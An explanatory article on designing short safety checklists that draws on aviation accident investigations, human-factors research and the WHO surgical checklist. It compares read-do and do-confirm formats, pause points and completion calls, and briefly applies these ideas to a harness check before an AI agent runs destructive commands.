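# How to design a short safety checklist: read-do and do-confirm formats, pause points, critical items, and their use by AI agents before destructive commands

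## What a checklist does and where the design guidance comes from

A checklist is a short list of steps or settings that people go through at a fixed point in their work to make sure they haven't missed anything vital. Airline pilots run several on every flight, from a paper card or a screen, and much of the written advice on designing checklists comes from aviation. A checklist lets pilots recheck steps that skilled people still miss when they are tired, interrupted, or led by habit to see what they expect. It is too short to teach them how to start the engines or set the aircraft up for takeoff, which they already know.

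Before takeoff, for example, pilots extend the wing flaps, panels along the rear edge of the wing that let it lift the aircraft at low speed. If the crew forget to extend them, the jet still taxis normally. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, point out that on the ground the crew feel nothing wrong in the controls and can usually see nothing wrong from the cockpit windows. They discover the omission when they try to lift off.

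In December 1968 a Pan American cargo Boeing 707 crashed in this way on leaving Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska, and all three crew members died. According to *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), from the trade publication AIN, the first officer lowered the flaps before taxiing and the captain raised them again for de-icing. The crew knew the flaps had to be lowered again, because the first officer remarked that they had better not forget them. The airline's before-taxi checklist included the flaps, but it came too early to help, and the before-takeoff checklist did not include them.

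### Challenge and response on one item

Each line of a checklist, called an item, has two parts. The challenge names the thing to check, and the response gives the state it must be in. By the time an airline crew reach the flaps item, one of them has normally set the flaps from memory during what pilots call a flow, a practiced sweep of hands and eyes across the panels. One pilot reads "flaps" from the card, and both pilots look at the flap handle and its indicator. The other pilot calls out the setting, such as "fifteen", and the reader moves to the next line.

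The protection comes from checking the indicators between the challenge and the reply, and a crew can skip that check while saying the right words. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, the cockpit recorder picked up the challenge "flaps" and the proper reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", although the flaps and slats were retracted. According to AIN, the indicators would have shown zero and no green light. Investigators found less than a second between challenge and reply, which left little time to check them.

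This crew was not unusual in answering by rote. Almost all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed agreed that running the list often became an automatic routine, which some called a "sing-song". Many also said they had at some point looked straight at a wrong setting, perceived it as the right one and replied accordingly. According to Degani and Wiener, someone who has checked a handle hundreds of times and always found it in the same place expects it there so strongly that the expectation can override what they see.

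### Normal and non-normal checklists

A normal checklist is one that a crew runs on every flight to make sure the aircraft is set up correctly for the next phase. Airlines have a series of them, such as Before Start, Taxi, Before Takeoff and Landing. They matter most before takeoff, approach and landing. Those phases take up 27 percent of an average flight but account for 76.3 percent of the accidents that destroy an aircraft, according to a 1988 Boeing count that Degani and Wiener cite.

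Pilots use a non-normal checklist, also called an abnormal or emergency checklist, after a fault or an emergency. Airlines usually keep these lists in a separate handbook. Some begin with memory items, steps so urgent that the pilot does them at once from memory and then verifies them on the list. Many airlines also have an expanded checklist, which explains the same steps more fully. Crews study it in training and are not meant to consult it in flight, which is partly why the cockpit version can be so short.

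Normal and non-normal checklists have similar aims, and in Degani and Wiener's view the main difference is how often pilots use them. A pilot on short routes may go through the normal lists three to ten times a day and find everything in order nearly every time. The same pilot seldom opens a non-normal list with passengers aboard, and knows that mishandling it could turn a routine fault into an accident. Designers of normal lists therefore have to plan for a reader who is likely to be bored and to expect no surprises, while the reader of a non-normal list is under stress and may never have used it outside a simulator. Advice for one kind of list may not suit the other, and the main American and British sources each deal with only one.

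### Configuration redundancy and mutual redundancy

A crew that sets the flaps from memory and then confirms them from the checklist deals with the same setting twice. Degani and Wiener call this protection configuration redundancy. If two pilots take part in the check, each may also catch the other's mistake, which Degani and Wiener call mutual redundancy.

With a do-confirm list, the crew do the work first and then use the list to confirm the critical steps, so they have two protections, the check against the list and each other. With a read-do list, a pilot reads each item and then carries it out, so there is no earlier setting to confirm and the crew can rely only on each other.

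In practice, crews lose these protections without noticing. Degani and Wiener, watching from the spare seat in the cockpit, saw pilots read out the challenges with their eyes fixed on the card, so they never cross-checked their partner. The other pilot often gave the correct response immediately, from memory of having set the item, particularly during the busy minutes of an approach. With long lists, some pilots saved time by setting each switch only when they reached it on the list. This turned a do-confirm list into a read-do list and removed the configuration redundancy.

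Several airlines deliberately gave up mutual redundancy during certain phases of flight by letting the pilot who was not flying read each challenge and answer it alone. They did this when new aircraft no longer had a flight engineer. On older airliners, the engineer was less busy with steering and radio calls than the pilots, and so could run the checklist and monitor how well it was done.

A second person can also fail to catch an omission. A designer who counts on one as a safeguard assumes that this person will look and speak up. In one incident report, a first officer left out the flap item and took off with the flaps up, and the captain admitted to having grown a little complacent because the first officer was so competent. Two of the six Boeing 757 crews that Degani observed ran none of their in-flight checklists for a whole leg. In both crews, the captain was supposed to read the checklists,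 and the first officer did not comment on the omission.

### How the American guidance arose

In the 1980s, US regulations required every airline to have a checklist but offered almost no guidance on how to design one. The federal rule called for a procedure that crews could follow without relying on memory for the items, and did not mention method or layout. Each airline designed its own list, and a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector approved or rejected it with no internal FAA criteria to follow.

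In 1969, after the Alaska crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, asked for a review of airline checklists. It wanted each list to remind the crew, immediately before takeoff, of every item critical to safe flight. The board later named misuse of a checklist among the probable causes of three accidents that happened within 15 months in 1987 and 1988: a commuter aircraft at New Orleans, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 at Detroit, and the Delta flight at Dallas.

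At the Detroit inquiry, Earl Wiener, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape equipment and procedures), testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. The board later recommended that the FAA convene a research group to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist made crews perform better. The FAA's own circulars to airlines and inspectors offered little guidance on design. One asked for "clear, concise, and legible form" but did not explain what that meant.

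The best-known statement of the gap comes from a man who then helped to fill it, which is a little awkward. However, Degani and Wiener also found almost nothing about the checklists then in use when they searched databases of American and Western European work, and the board evidently took the point seriously.

### What Degani and Wiener did

*Human factors of flight-deck checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1991) grew out of a master's thesis that Asaf Degani wrote under Wiener's direction at the University of Miami. Its cover is dated May 1990, but NASA's catalogue lists it under 1991. The study covers only normal checklists, mainly paper ones.

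The observations covered 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours, at one US airline that flew Boeing 737s and 757s on short and medium routes. The crews did not know what the observer was specifically looking for. Degani and Wiener made similar observations in Airbus simulators. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven major US airlines, and promised to destroy the notes afterwards.

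They also searched written reports from the safety board's accident files, an international database of 12,000 accidents, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA scheme in which pilots and controllers volunteer accounts of their own incidents. They decided against any statistical analysis of these reports because most accident reports recorded what happened to the aircraft but not which kind of checklist error had contributed, and voluntary reports over-represent the incidents that pilots feel moved to write about.

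The study is therefore good evidence of how a checklist can fail, but weak evidence of how often each failure happens. Degani and Wiener set out to study the printed card as a display, but came to think the core problem was the ideas behind the lists and the social reasons some pilots misused or ignored them. They say plainly that design has limits, because nobody can make a captain use the checklist.

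An appendix sets out 16 guidelines. Most concern the list itself: its length, the order of its items, the wording of responses and its timing relative to other work. The last three address pressure to keep to schedule, the conduct of FAA inspectors and airline mergers. The authors say that these are not specifications and that some may conflict. For example, they want items to follow the layout of the cockpit panels but also want the most critical items near the top. When these conflict, they would usually put the critical items first. They did not test any of the 16 in an experiment, so the guidelines are reasoned advice from two people who had watched many checklists in use.

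AIN reports that airlines did not make human factors a priority in checklist design until the early 2000s, and that business jet makers have only recently taken the research seriously.

### The British guidance and its withdrawal

British guidance started with emergency checklists, in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (CAP 676, 2006). The first issue, in September 1997, dealt mainly with physical design and layout. The second, in January 2006, added an assessment tool and advice on common errors in using checklists. The third, in August 2006, made small improvements to the tool.

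The tool in CAP 676 is a table of yes-or-no questions about an existing checklist, most with a reason and a suggested remedy. The questions include whether the crew can keep their place with a thumb without covering the text, and whether the memory items come at the beginning. The table makes CAP 676 easier to apply immediately than the NASA guidelines, but its recommendations are still a regulator's advice and vary in how much research supports them.

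The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists* (CAP 708) covers checklists on cockpit screens. The consultancy RM Consultants developed it for the regulator, which intended airlines to use it alongside CAP 676.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority now lists CAP 676 and CAP 708 as withdrawn, with the date 20 November 2026, and its notices name no replacement for either. At the start of that month, it still listed the 2006 issue of CAP 676 as current. The notices also repeat an older warning that European regulations had made parts of the text out of date. The withdrawal does not refute the advice on legibility or memory items, but designers can no longer cite either document as the regulator's current position.

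### From Boeing to the operating room

The ideas reached medicine, and then general readers, largely through a visit by Atul Gawande, a surgeon working with the World Health Organization on a checklist for operations, to Daniel Boorman, who designed checklists at Boeing. Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) passed on Boorman's practical rules and made the names "read-do" and "do-confirm" familiar outside aviation. Degani and Wiener had called roughly the same two formats the "do-list" and "challenge-response". They had also recorded the pilots' phrase "killer items" for steps that skilled people are known to miss and that could be catastrophic to omit.

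### The same problem for AI agents

Here, an agent is an AI model that acts by issuing commands to software tools, for instance to edit files or change a database. The harness is the ordinary program that runs the model, passes its commands to the tools and can refuse them. A destructive command deletes or overwrites something and is hard or impossible to undo. An agent that can correctly delete a test database may still send the command to the live one, and, as with the flaps, the mistake may go unnoticed until it is too late. A designer can add a check after the agent proposes a command and before the harness runs it. The choices are much the same as in a cockpit. The designer has to decide which commands should trigger the check, which few items belong on it and how to word them. The designer also has to decide whether the answers will come from a fresh reading of the system or from the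 agent's existing assumptions about it.

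## Choosing the moment: pause points, interruptions and completion

A pause point is a defined moment in the work when people stop and run the checklist. It should come late enough that nobody will change the settings again, but early enough to leave time to fix an error. It also needs a cue that people cannot easily miss, ideally an event that must happen before the work can continue.

Some checklists are run too early, before every item can be completed. In one incident report that Degani and Wiener quote, a crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived. They deferred the item, finished the list and took off. About ten minutes later, the second officer noticed that nobody had fueled the aircraft. According to the report, crews at that airline's Denver base finished the preflight list before the fuel was aboard in about three-quarters of departures.

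Someone can also change a setting after a correct check. Another crew had confirmed at Newark that the engine start levers were in the cutoff position. Mechanics in Chicago then left all three in idle after a repair, and the shorter checklist for intermediate stops did not include the levers. The captain discovered the error while starting an engine.

The cue to start a checklist is often its weakest part, because even skilled people can forget to call for the list, just as they forget the steps on it. At the airlines that Degani and Wiener studied, the captain or the pilot flying had to judge when to call for each list and remember whether the crew had finished the one before. Many pilots used their own cues, such as the doors closing for the Before Start list or passing 18,000 feet for the Descent list. Airline procedures seldom included these cues, and a busy pilot could miss one.

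### Northwest Flight 255

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after taking off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people aboard and two people on the ground. Its flaps and slats, the panels on the back and front edges of the wings that add lift at low speed, were retracted. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the Taxi checklist to make sure the flaps and slats were extended (*Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport*, 1988).

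At Northwest, the first officer extended the flaps without waiting for an order, some time after the aircraft cleared the parking ramp. The captain then called for the Taxi list, which began with the flaps. Both pilots had to check the setting and say it aloud. If the captain was slow to call for the list, the first officer was supposed to ask about it. Crews usually finished the list within a minute or two of starting to taxi.

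Flight 255 left the gate about half an hour late, and its final stop in California had a night curfew. Controllers had just changed the direction of takeoffs, so the crew had to use a runway they had not planned for. As the aircraft began to move, the first officer used a second radio to copy the latest airport information while the captain talked to a flight attendant about the head count. One of the pilots then mentioned the takeoff speeds (third on the Taxi list) and the captain mentioned the trim (second), but nobody mentioned the flaps.

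The captain then asked whether the aircraft was light enough for the new, shorter runway, and the first officer had to look it up in a manual. Meanwhile the captain missed a turn, and they had to sort out their route with the ground controller. By the time they had settled the weight question, they had been taxiing for nearly five minutes. They spent about the next minute discussing what kind of small aircraft they could see through the windscreen. At the runway, the first officer went through the Before Takeoff list, whose four items did not include the flaps.

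Lauber (1989), a psychologist and then a member of the NTSB, analyzed the accident in *Northwest 255 at DTW*. He describes skilled work as a chain of "scripts", each triggered by the one before. Clearance to push back had prompted this crew to run the Before Start list, and starting the engines had prompted the After Start list. No such event prompted the first officer to move the flap lever or the captain to call for the Taxi list. Both steps were due sometime early in the taxi, and after that nothing reminded the crew to do them.

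The NTSB similarly thought the crew probably believed they had run the list, because they had always finished it by the time they had taxied that long and that far. Habit may have misled the first officer about the flaps in the same way.

The rule that one pilot should prompt the other did not help either. The captain called for only the first of the four lists before takeoff. Nobody started the Taxi list, and the first officer started the other two without asking the captain. Neither seemed uncomfortable with this. The NTSB concluded that the captain had come to depend on the first officer to start the lists, so nobody backed up the first officer's memory when he became distracted.

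The crew had one more clue on the runway, when the automatic throttle would not engage because they had not set the thrust computer, another item on the Taxi list. The captain found the fault and they corrected it within seconds, but it did not make them wonder what else they had missed. This does not surprise Lauber, because experiments have long shown that people are slow to give up a belief. A recorded voice should have warned them about the flaps and slats as they advanced the throttles, but the warning system had no electrical power, and investigators could not determine why.

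The crew's first sign of serious trouble was the stall warning, which came half a second after liftoff. The aircraft struck a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the end of the runway. With the flaps and slats set properly, it would have cleared that point by 600 feet, according to the NTSB.

In May 1985 Republic Airlines, which later merged with Northwest, added the flaps to its Taxi list so that crews could set them once, as they began to taxi. It kept them on the Before Takeoff list for a transition period, then removed them in December 1986, eight months before the accident. That decision looks worse in hindsight because the Before Takeoff list had an obvious cue, the line where aircraft hold short of the runway, and the change left the flaps only on the Taxi list, which had the vaguest cue.

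Other crews have made the same omission and been luckier. One captain, whose report Degani and Wiener quote, shut down an engine to save fuel in a long line for takeoff. The airline's new owner did not allow crews to run the Taxi checklist on one engine, so he postponed it. He called for the Before Takeoff checklist while rolling onto the runway, with another aircraft close to landing. When he advanced the power, a voice alarm warned him about the flaps and slats.

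Lauber recommends that a discrete, identifiable event cue every list, and that the procedures name the person who starts it. For the Taxi list, he suggests the start of taxiing or departure from the ramp as the cue. Departure from the ramp suits the flaps better, because Northwest's first officers could not extend them until the aircraft was clear of the obstacles around the gates.

### Leaving time to recover

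Even a crew who remember a checklist can run it too late to do much about the problems it reveals. Degani and Wiener explain this using the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling. A tightly coupled system has so little slack between steps that nobody can pause to sort out a problem. A checklist on its own has plenty of slack, since the crew can pause between any two items, but it loses that slack when a designer schedules it too close to the task it is meant to protect.

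Several airlines required pilots to run the takeoff checklist on the active runway or just before entering it. At that point the pilots are also listening to the tower, watching for aircraft on approach and preparing for takeoff, so they have less attention to give to any error they discover.

The Delta crew at Dallas in 1988 had a list with the same weakness. The flaps item came in the last part of the Taxi list, after a delayed engine start. The crew believed they were fourth in line for takeoff when they began that start, but within 15 seconds the tower cleared them onto the runway. On the recording, investigators heard the crew's manner change as they hurried to finish the list. The reply to "flaps" that took less than a second came during this rush, so poor discipline is only part of the explanation.

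Crews can create the same pressure themselves. During the field study, one captain repeatedly delayed starting an engine until the aircraft was taxiing, even with ample fuel and almost no queue ahead. He then had to steer, watch for landing traffic and start the engine at the same time, for almost no saving.

Degani and Wiener advise crews to finish the Taxi list as close as possible to the gate and as far as possible from active runways. This leaves time to recover from an error and frees the crew to concentrate on taxiing. In one incident, both pilots were busy with the list as they approached a runway that the captain mistook for a taxiway. He began preparing to turn, then saw another aircraft starting its takeoff and braked just short of the runway.

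The drawback of this advice is that the first minutes of taxi are busy too. The NTSB noted that crews are then making radio contact, working through a congested ramp and fitting in with other traffic, and that a captain may sometimes have to delay the list. A crew that plans to finish early has time to delay the list and still complete it before reaching the runway.

How much spare time a checklist needs depends partly on whether someone would notice an omission in some other way. One airline required the flaps to be fully down before pilots could call the Landing list complete, so some crews were still finishing it 500 feet above the height at which they had to decide whether to land. Another airline ended the list when the first stage of the leading-edge flaps came out, even though the pilots still had more flap to extend.

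The earlier ending is reasonable because pilots need the flaps to slow down and descend, and can feel their effect in flight. Degani and Wiener searched NASA's incident reports from 1983 to 1989 and found no case of an airline or military transport crew landing without flaps, but many in which crews missed other duties while running the Landing list just before touchdown. Before takeoff, pilots can't feel the effect of the flaps, so the flaps need a more careful check.

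### Settings that change after the check

A good argument for checking late is that the correct settings can change. The correct flap setting depends on the aircraft's weight and the runway length, among other things, so a change of wind or a takeoff from partway along the runway can make the first calculation wrong. This is presumably why the safety board, after the Alaska crash, wanted a reminder immediately before takeoff.

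A few settings cannot be made early. On the commuter aircraft that crashed at New Orleans in 1987, the crew had to advance the engine speed levers just before takeoff, as the last item on the Before Takeoff list. A controller was pressing the crew to hurry. Both pilots had much more experience on another type of aircraft, where crews set the levers before taxiing, and investigators thought the pilots had fallen back on that habit.

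Degani and Wiener recommend checking some items twice. For example, the crew set and check the flaps early in the ground phase, when there is time to correct a mistake, and check them again before takeoff in case something has changed. Only one or two very critical items that new information might alter need a second check.

With two checks, the crew also doesn't have to wait for the final runway assignment before setting the flaps. One of the NTSB's speculations about Flight 255 was that the first officer delayed extending the flaps until he knew which runway they would use. Under a two-check rule, he would have set them for the expected runway and corrected them if necessary. But the second check must be very short and come before the aircraft enters the runway, or it brings back the tight coupling that the first check was meant to avoid.

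### When something interrupts the list

A well-chosen moment reduces interruptions but does not eliminate them. In *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2001) report, based on observations of scheduled airline flights, that many different events interrupt pilots as they prepare to depart.

In April 1983 a Republic Airlines DC-9-82 lost both engines at 35,000 feet over Utah. The wing tanks were empty, but the center tank still held all the fuel the flight needed. The crew should have switched on the center tank's pumps shortly after takeoff. This was an item on the Climb checklist, which the pilot not flying read and answered alone. During the takeoff a knob came off the autopilot panel and distracted both pilots, and the captain called for the Climb checklist earlier than usual.

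The first officer was new to the aircraft and thought the captain wanted to keep the flaps and slats out during a turn. He planned to stop partway down the list, before the hydraulic pumps, and wait for the order to retract the flaps and slats. The order came while he was still working through the items, followed by a radio call to change frequency. He dealt with both and went back to the list. He later wrote that he might have left the center pumps off.

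When the engines stopped, the crew ran the emergency checklist and switched on all the fuel pumps. Both engines restarted by 12,200 feet, and the flight landed at Las Vegas.

A paper card looks the same whether the crew have done none of it or half of it, so the reader has to remember where they were. The psychologist Donald Broadbent told Degani and Wiener that people hold their place as a kind of pointer in working memory, and that almost any other activity can displace it. A radio call is especially disruptive because the pilot has to listen to it, remember it and repeat it. Some pilots keep a thumb on the current line, but then they have to hold the card until the interruption ends.

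In *Checklist Interruption and Resumption*, Linde and Goguen studied 14 crews flying a full simulated mission and found that the length of interruptions mattered rather than their number. If that holds on real flights, a crew should worry more about a two-minute conversation than about several brief radio calls.

Several airlines tell the pilot reading the checklist to say "hold on" and name the item where they stopped, so that both pilots can remember the place. Most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did this, and Linde and Goguen found the same in the simulator. Neither finding explains why, but a likely reason is that the pilot has to make the call just as something else demands attention, and often expects to return to the list in a few seconds.

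A simpler rule is to start again from the top, so that nobody has to remember where they stopped. One US airline required this, and Lauber wants any interruption to trigger a restart automatically, within reason. Restarting a four-item list takes seconds. On a long list, the crew must repeat many items they have just checked, perhaps more than once, and they will be tempted to guess their place instead. Degani and Wiener therefore think the rule is reasonable only for fairly short lists.

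For emergency checklists, the UK Civil Aviation Authority recommended in CAP 676 that crews recheck the actions they have already completed. This is safer than repeating them, because a crew who have shut down an engine should confirm that it was the right one without working the controls again. Rechecking still takes time, which a crew in an emergency may not have. CAP 676 also asked airlines to have a policy for actions that crews postpone until later in the flight.

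Checklists can also interrupt other work. Degani and Wiener cite a 1979 NASA study of 169 airline reports about distraction, in which a checklist was the distraction in 22. In all 22, the crew had put the checklist ahead of air traffic control's requirements, and they were nearly always doing other work at the same time. Crews therefore shouldn't be required to finish every list without stopping. They need to be able to stop safely, which is easier with a short list and a firm rule for resuming it.

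### Calling the list complete

An interruption does the most harm when nobody notices that the checklist is unfinished. A report published by the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (2006) describes a pilot who landed on a wet, downhill runway and found that the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The aircraft ran off the end and hit a runway light. The pilot later realized that they had never finished the interrupted In Range checklist, which included arming the reversers.

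The safeguard is a completion call. After the last item, the reader makes a statement such as "Before Start checklist complete." Degani and Wiener regard this call as the only reliable sign that the crew have finished a paper checklist. It also lets both pilots turn their attention to other work.

Some airlines printed the completion call as the last line of each checklist, others required it without printing it, and a few did not use it. Where it was not printed, many pilots omitted or mumbled it. The only sign that the checklist was finished was then a pilot returning the card to its place above the instrument panel, which the other pilot might not see.

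Degani and Wiener recommend printing the completion call as the last item on the checklist. They quote a pilot whose crew, running late out of Chicago, let a mechanic push the aircraft back before they had finished the Before Start list. The mechanic then had trouble disconnecting the tow bar, because a hydraulic system may still have been under pressure, and was fortunate not to be hurt. The pilot has since kept the card on top of the radar screen until the list is complete. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, in CAP 676, also asked for a printed end marker at every point where an emergency procedure can finish, because some procedures branch and end in several places.

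A missing completion call can also reveal that the crew have skipped a whole list, but only if crews make the call every time. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) treats missing one list and carrying on with the next as a distinct error, and gives Flight 255 as the best example. The captain might have noticed that nobody had announced the end of the Taxi list, but the first officer had not announced the end of the After Start list either, so the silence was not unusual.

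### Three pause points in surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist applies the same idea outside aviation. According to Boston University's *Medical Advice from Atul Gawande*, it has 19 items split between three pause points and takes about two minutes in all.

The surgical team first stops before anesthesia to confirm the patient's identity and consent, the procedure and the site of the incision, while the patient is still awake and can correct a mistake. They stop again before the incision to introduce themselves by name and role. They stop a last time before the patient leaves the operating room, to confirm which procedure they carried out and discuss the main concerns for recovery while the people who know the answers are still together.

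Each pause point in a surgical checklist comes just before a step that is hard to reverse and that the team cannot take without noticing. A hospital can therefore require the checklist before that step, and nobody has to judge when to start it. Surgical teams also have more time than pilots on a runway, since they can usually wait a minute before the first cut while someone settles a doubt.

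## Choosing between read-do and do-confirm

The crew read each step on a read-do list and then carry it out. They use a do-confirm list to check work they have already done from memory. A designer has to choose the format early because it determines which steps to include. A read-do list needs every step the crew must take, but a do-confirm list needs only those that would be dangerous to miss.

### One task in both formats

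*Checklist Discipline* (Albright, 2018), an article for business-jet pilots, reproduces one operator's checklist for use after starting the engines of a Gulfstream G150. One of its 16 items is the auxiliary hydraulic pump, which should be in automatic with the pressure at 3,000.

If the crew use the list as do-confirm, the pilot in the left seat sets the switches on the panels from memory, including the one for the pump, and then calls for the checklist. When the other pilot reads out the pump line, both look at the switch and the gauge, and the left-seat pilot replies "auto, three thousand". If they use the list as read-do, nobody touches the pump until the reader reaches that line. The left-seat pilot then sets the switch, checks the pressure and gives the same reply.

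An interruption affects the two versions differently. Suppose a radio call comes just before the pump. In the do-confirm version, the pilot may go back to the wrong switch and leave the pump off, but both pilots will check it a minute or so later when they run the list. In the read-do version, the reader may resume one line too low and skip the pump, and no later item covers it. Degani and Wiener warn that a mistake in this format can easily go unnoticed once something breaks the sequence. Albright strongly prefers read-do but concedes that if the crew miss a step, nobody looks at it again.

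Read-do includes its own check. In the FAA's version, the crew verify each action before the reader goes on, so they should notice if an action didn't work, such as when a pump is switched on but producing no pressure. This check doesn't catch a line that the reader skips.

### The names in use

Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto* popularized the names "read-do" and "do-confirm". It recounts Boorman's advice that a designer must choose between the two formats, and it compares a read-do list to a recipe. Degani and Wiener had called the same format a "cook book" approach nearly twenty years earlier.

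FAA Order 8900.1 has its own pair of names for the two formats. The FAA told the Flight Safety Foundation that its inspectors use the order when they accept or approve checklists. Albright's *Checklist Philosophy* quotes the relevant section at length. *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals* (Turner and Huntley, 1991), a study for the FAA, used another pair.

| Where the names come from | Do-confirm | Read-do |
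|---|---|---|
| Boorman, as told by Gawande | do-confirm | read-do |
| Degani and Wiener | challenge-response, or "challenge-verification-response" | do-list, or "call-do-response" |
| FAA Order 8900.1 | do-verify, or "clean-up" | challenge-do-verify |
| Turner and Huntley | "done" list | "work" list |

The word "challenge" causes most of the confusion. "Challenge-verification-response" is do-confirm, because the crew do the work before anyone reads the challenge, whereas "challenge-do-verify" is read-do, because they do it afterwards. According to Albright, many pilots also call read-do "challenge/response", which is Degani and Wiener's name for do-confirm. Anyone borrowing advice about one of these methods should first check whether the crew act before or after the challenge is read.

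The sources also differ on how much a do-confirm list covers. Under the FAA's do-verify method, the crew complete every action on the list and then verify each one. Degani and Wiener, like Boorman, describe a list that confirms only a few critical items. The shorter list takes less time, but it doesn't help the crew catch errors in the steps it leaves out.

### What each format gives up

Do-confirm keeps configuration redundancy but needs people who can do the job from memory. Read-do gives up that redundancy but doesn't depend on memory.

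Authorities disagree about which format is better. The FAA warns in its order that do-verify carries a higher inherent risk of missing an item, while Degani and Wiener see the loss of configuration redundancy as a weakness of read-do. Both views are reasonable, and a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on.

For illustration, suppose that a practiced crew working from memory omits 1 step in 100. The conference paper *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification Calculations* (Bridges and Thomas, 2012) gives 1 error in 100 steps as about the best that process plant workers achieve on routine tasks. For airline pilots it gives 1 in 200, a figure from a few airline clients who do not like to report it.

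A relevant estimate for read-do lists comes from Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. They estimated that people who correctly use a list of more than ten items, checking off each one as they go, would omit about 3 in 1,000 items.

Let *c* be the fraction of omissions that the later check misses. A do-confirm list leaves 0.01 × *c* of the steps undone.

| Fraction of omissions the check misses (*c*) | Steps left undone with do-confirm | Steps left undone with read-do |
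|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

The top row assumes that the crew confirm each item as reliably as if they were starting afresh, which makes do-confirm a hundred times better than read-do. If the check misses one omission in ten, do-confirm is three times better. The two formats are equal when the check misses three in ten, and read-do is better when it misses more.

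The two formats tie when *c* equals the read-do omission rate divided by the memory omission rate, and do-confirm is better when *c* is smaller. For a list of ten items or fewer with check-off, Swain and Guttmann estimate a read-do omission rate of 1 in 1,000, which lowers the tie to *c* = 0.1. If pilots omit only 1 step in 200 from memory, the tie for a long list rises to 0.6.

Checking off each item also matters a great deal. Swain and Guttmann put the omission rate for a long list without check-off at 1 in 100, which is no better than the rate assumed here for working from memory. On these numbers, a long read-do list on an ordinary paper card, which has no check-off, would not reduce omissions. The US Air Force used read-do lists widely in its transport aircraft, but often on a scroll that the pilot wound past a marker line, so the crew could see which item was next.

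The calculation covers only omissions, not wrong settings. It also assumes that the crew run the list. If they forget a do-confirm list, they have still done 99 steps in 100, whereas with a forgotten read-do list they may have done none, though they are more likely to notice.

### Why the check misses so much

In the NRC handbook, Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone who routinely checks another person's work misses 1 error in 10 with a written list and 1 in 5 without one. These estimates are much worse than the *c* near the top of the table that a designer might hope for. Their range for the first figure is 0.05 to 0.5, which includes values on both sides of the tie.

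They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who caught between 30 and 90 percent of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. Inspectors tended to do worst when no more than 1 percent of the units were defective, when inspection was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect in each unit. Pilots confirming a checklist have much the same job, since they rarely find an omission, mostly look and reply, and check a different setting on each line.

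*c* rises mainly because of what the checker expects. Swain and Guttmann explain that a checker who thinks a colleague is reliable assumes the work is right and may miss an error in plain view. A checker may take more care over a novice's work, and for that kind of check Swain and Guttmann halve the miss rate to 1 in 20.

Engineers who estimate human error call this link between two people's mistakes dependence. Bridges and Thomas set out the standard equations for it. If *X* is the error rate of someone working without any such influence, the chance of a second failure after a first one is:

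- (1 + 19*X*)/20 with low dependence
- (1 + 6*X*)/7 with moderate dependence
- (1 + *X*)/2 with high dependence

With *X* = 0.003, *c* is about 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5. Even low dependence makes the check many times worse than an independent one, and high dependence takes it past the tie. The equations convert a judgement into a number by convention, so they can't show which level applies in a particular cockpit. Bridges and Thomas advise analysts to count people who have worked together for more than three days as one person, because trust builds quickly. A short-haul airline trip can last about that long.

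The problem is worse when people check their own work. Swain and Guttmann would give little or no credit for such checks. The magazine Flying advises a pilot flying alone to do a flow check before reading the list, since that is the only redundancy available. The advice is sensible because the list at least makes the pilot look at each setting again, but it doesn't equal a check by a second person.

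Making the check produce new evidence can lower *c*. For hands-on checks that involve a measurement or something similar, Swain and Guttmann put the miss rate lower, at 1 in 100. The nearest equivalent in a cockpit is a reply that the pilot can give only after reading a gauge.

They also reject the worry that people grow careless when they know someone will check their work. At *c* = 0.1, the check would do more harm than good only if it made a crew more than ten times as forgetful. They knew of no such case in the type of work they covered.

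### How the formats compare in use

Few published aviation figures compare the two methods directly, and the clearest come from Albright, who advocates one of them. He asked two very experienced Gulfstream G150 pilots to time both methods on the 16-item list described above. Over a series of trials, read-do took 1 minute 33 seconds and do-confirm took 2 minutes 17 seconds. In *Checklist Philosophy*, he gives average times for a larger jet, the Gulfstream IV, of 2 minutes 55 seconds for read-do and 3 minutes 14 seconds for do-confirm.

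With do-confirm, Albright's crews dealt with every item twice, once in the flow and once from the list. This offset the time many pilots would expect to save by moving through the panels without waiting for a reader, even though the operator had arranged the G150 list to suit a flow. The timings are therefore fair evidence against reading back a full-length list. They provide little evidence about a do-confirm list that covers only four or five critical steps, which would take much less time to confirm.

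Albright also ran a trial in a Gulfstream IV with one experienced crew and a 22-item list. For a month the crew used do-confirm and usually got every step right, but occasionally missed one or two. The next month they used read-do and made no mistakes. Albright rightly calls these results anecdotal. He gives no count of flights or errors, the crew may have improved with practice, and he doesn't say whether they caught the missed items during the confirming pass.

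His description of how the do-confirm crews worked is more useful. When he joined a flight department that flew the Gulfstream IV, the pilot flying would race through the flow. The other pilot then read the list as fast as possible, too busy to look at the settings, and the pilot flying answered, usually without looking either. Crews often reached the runway with a fuel pump off or something else unset.

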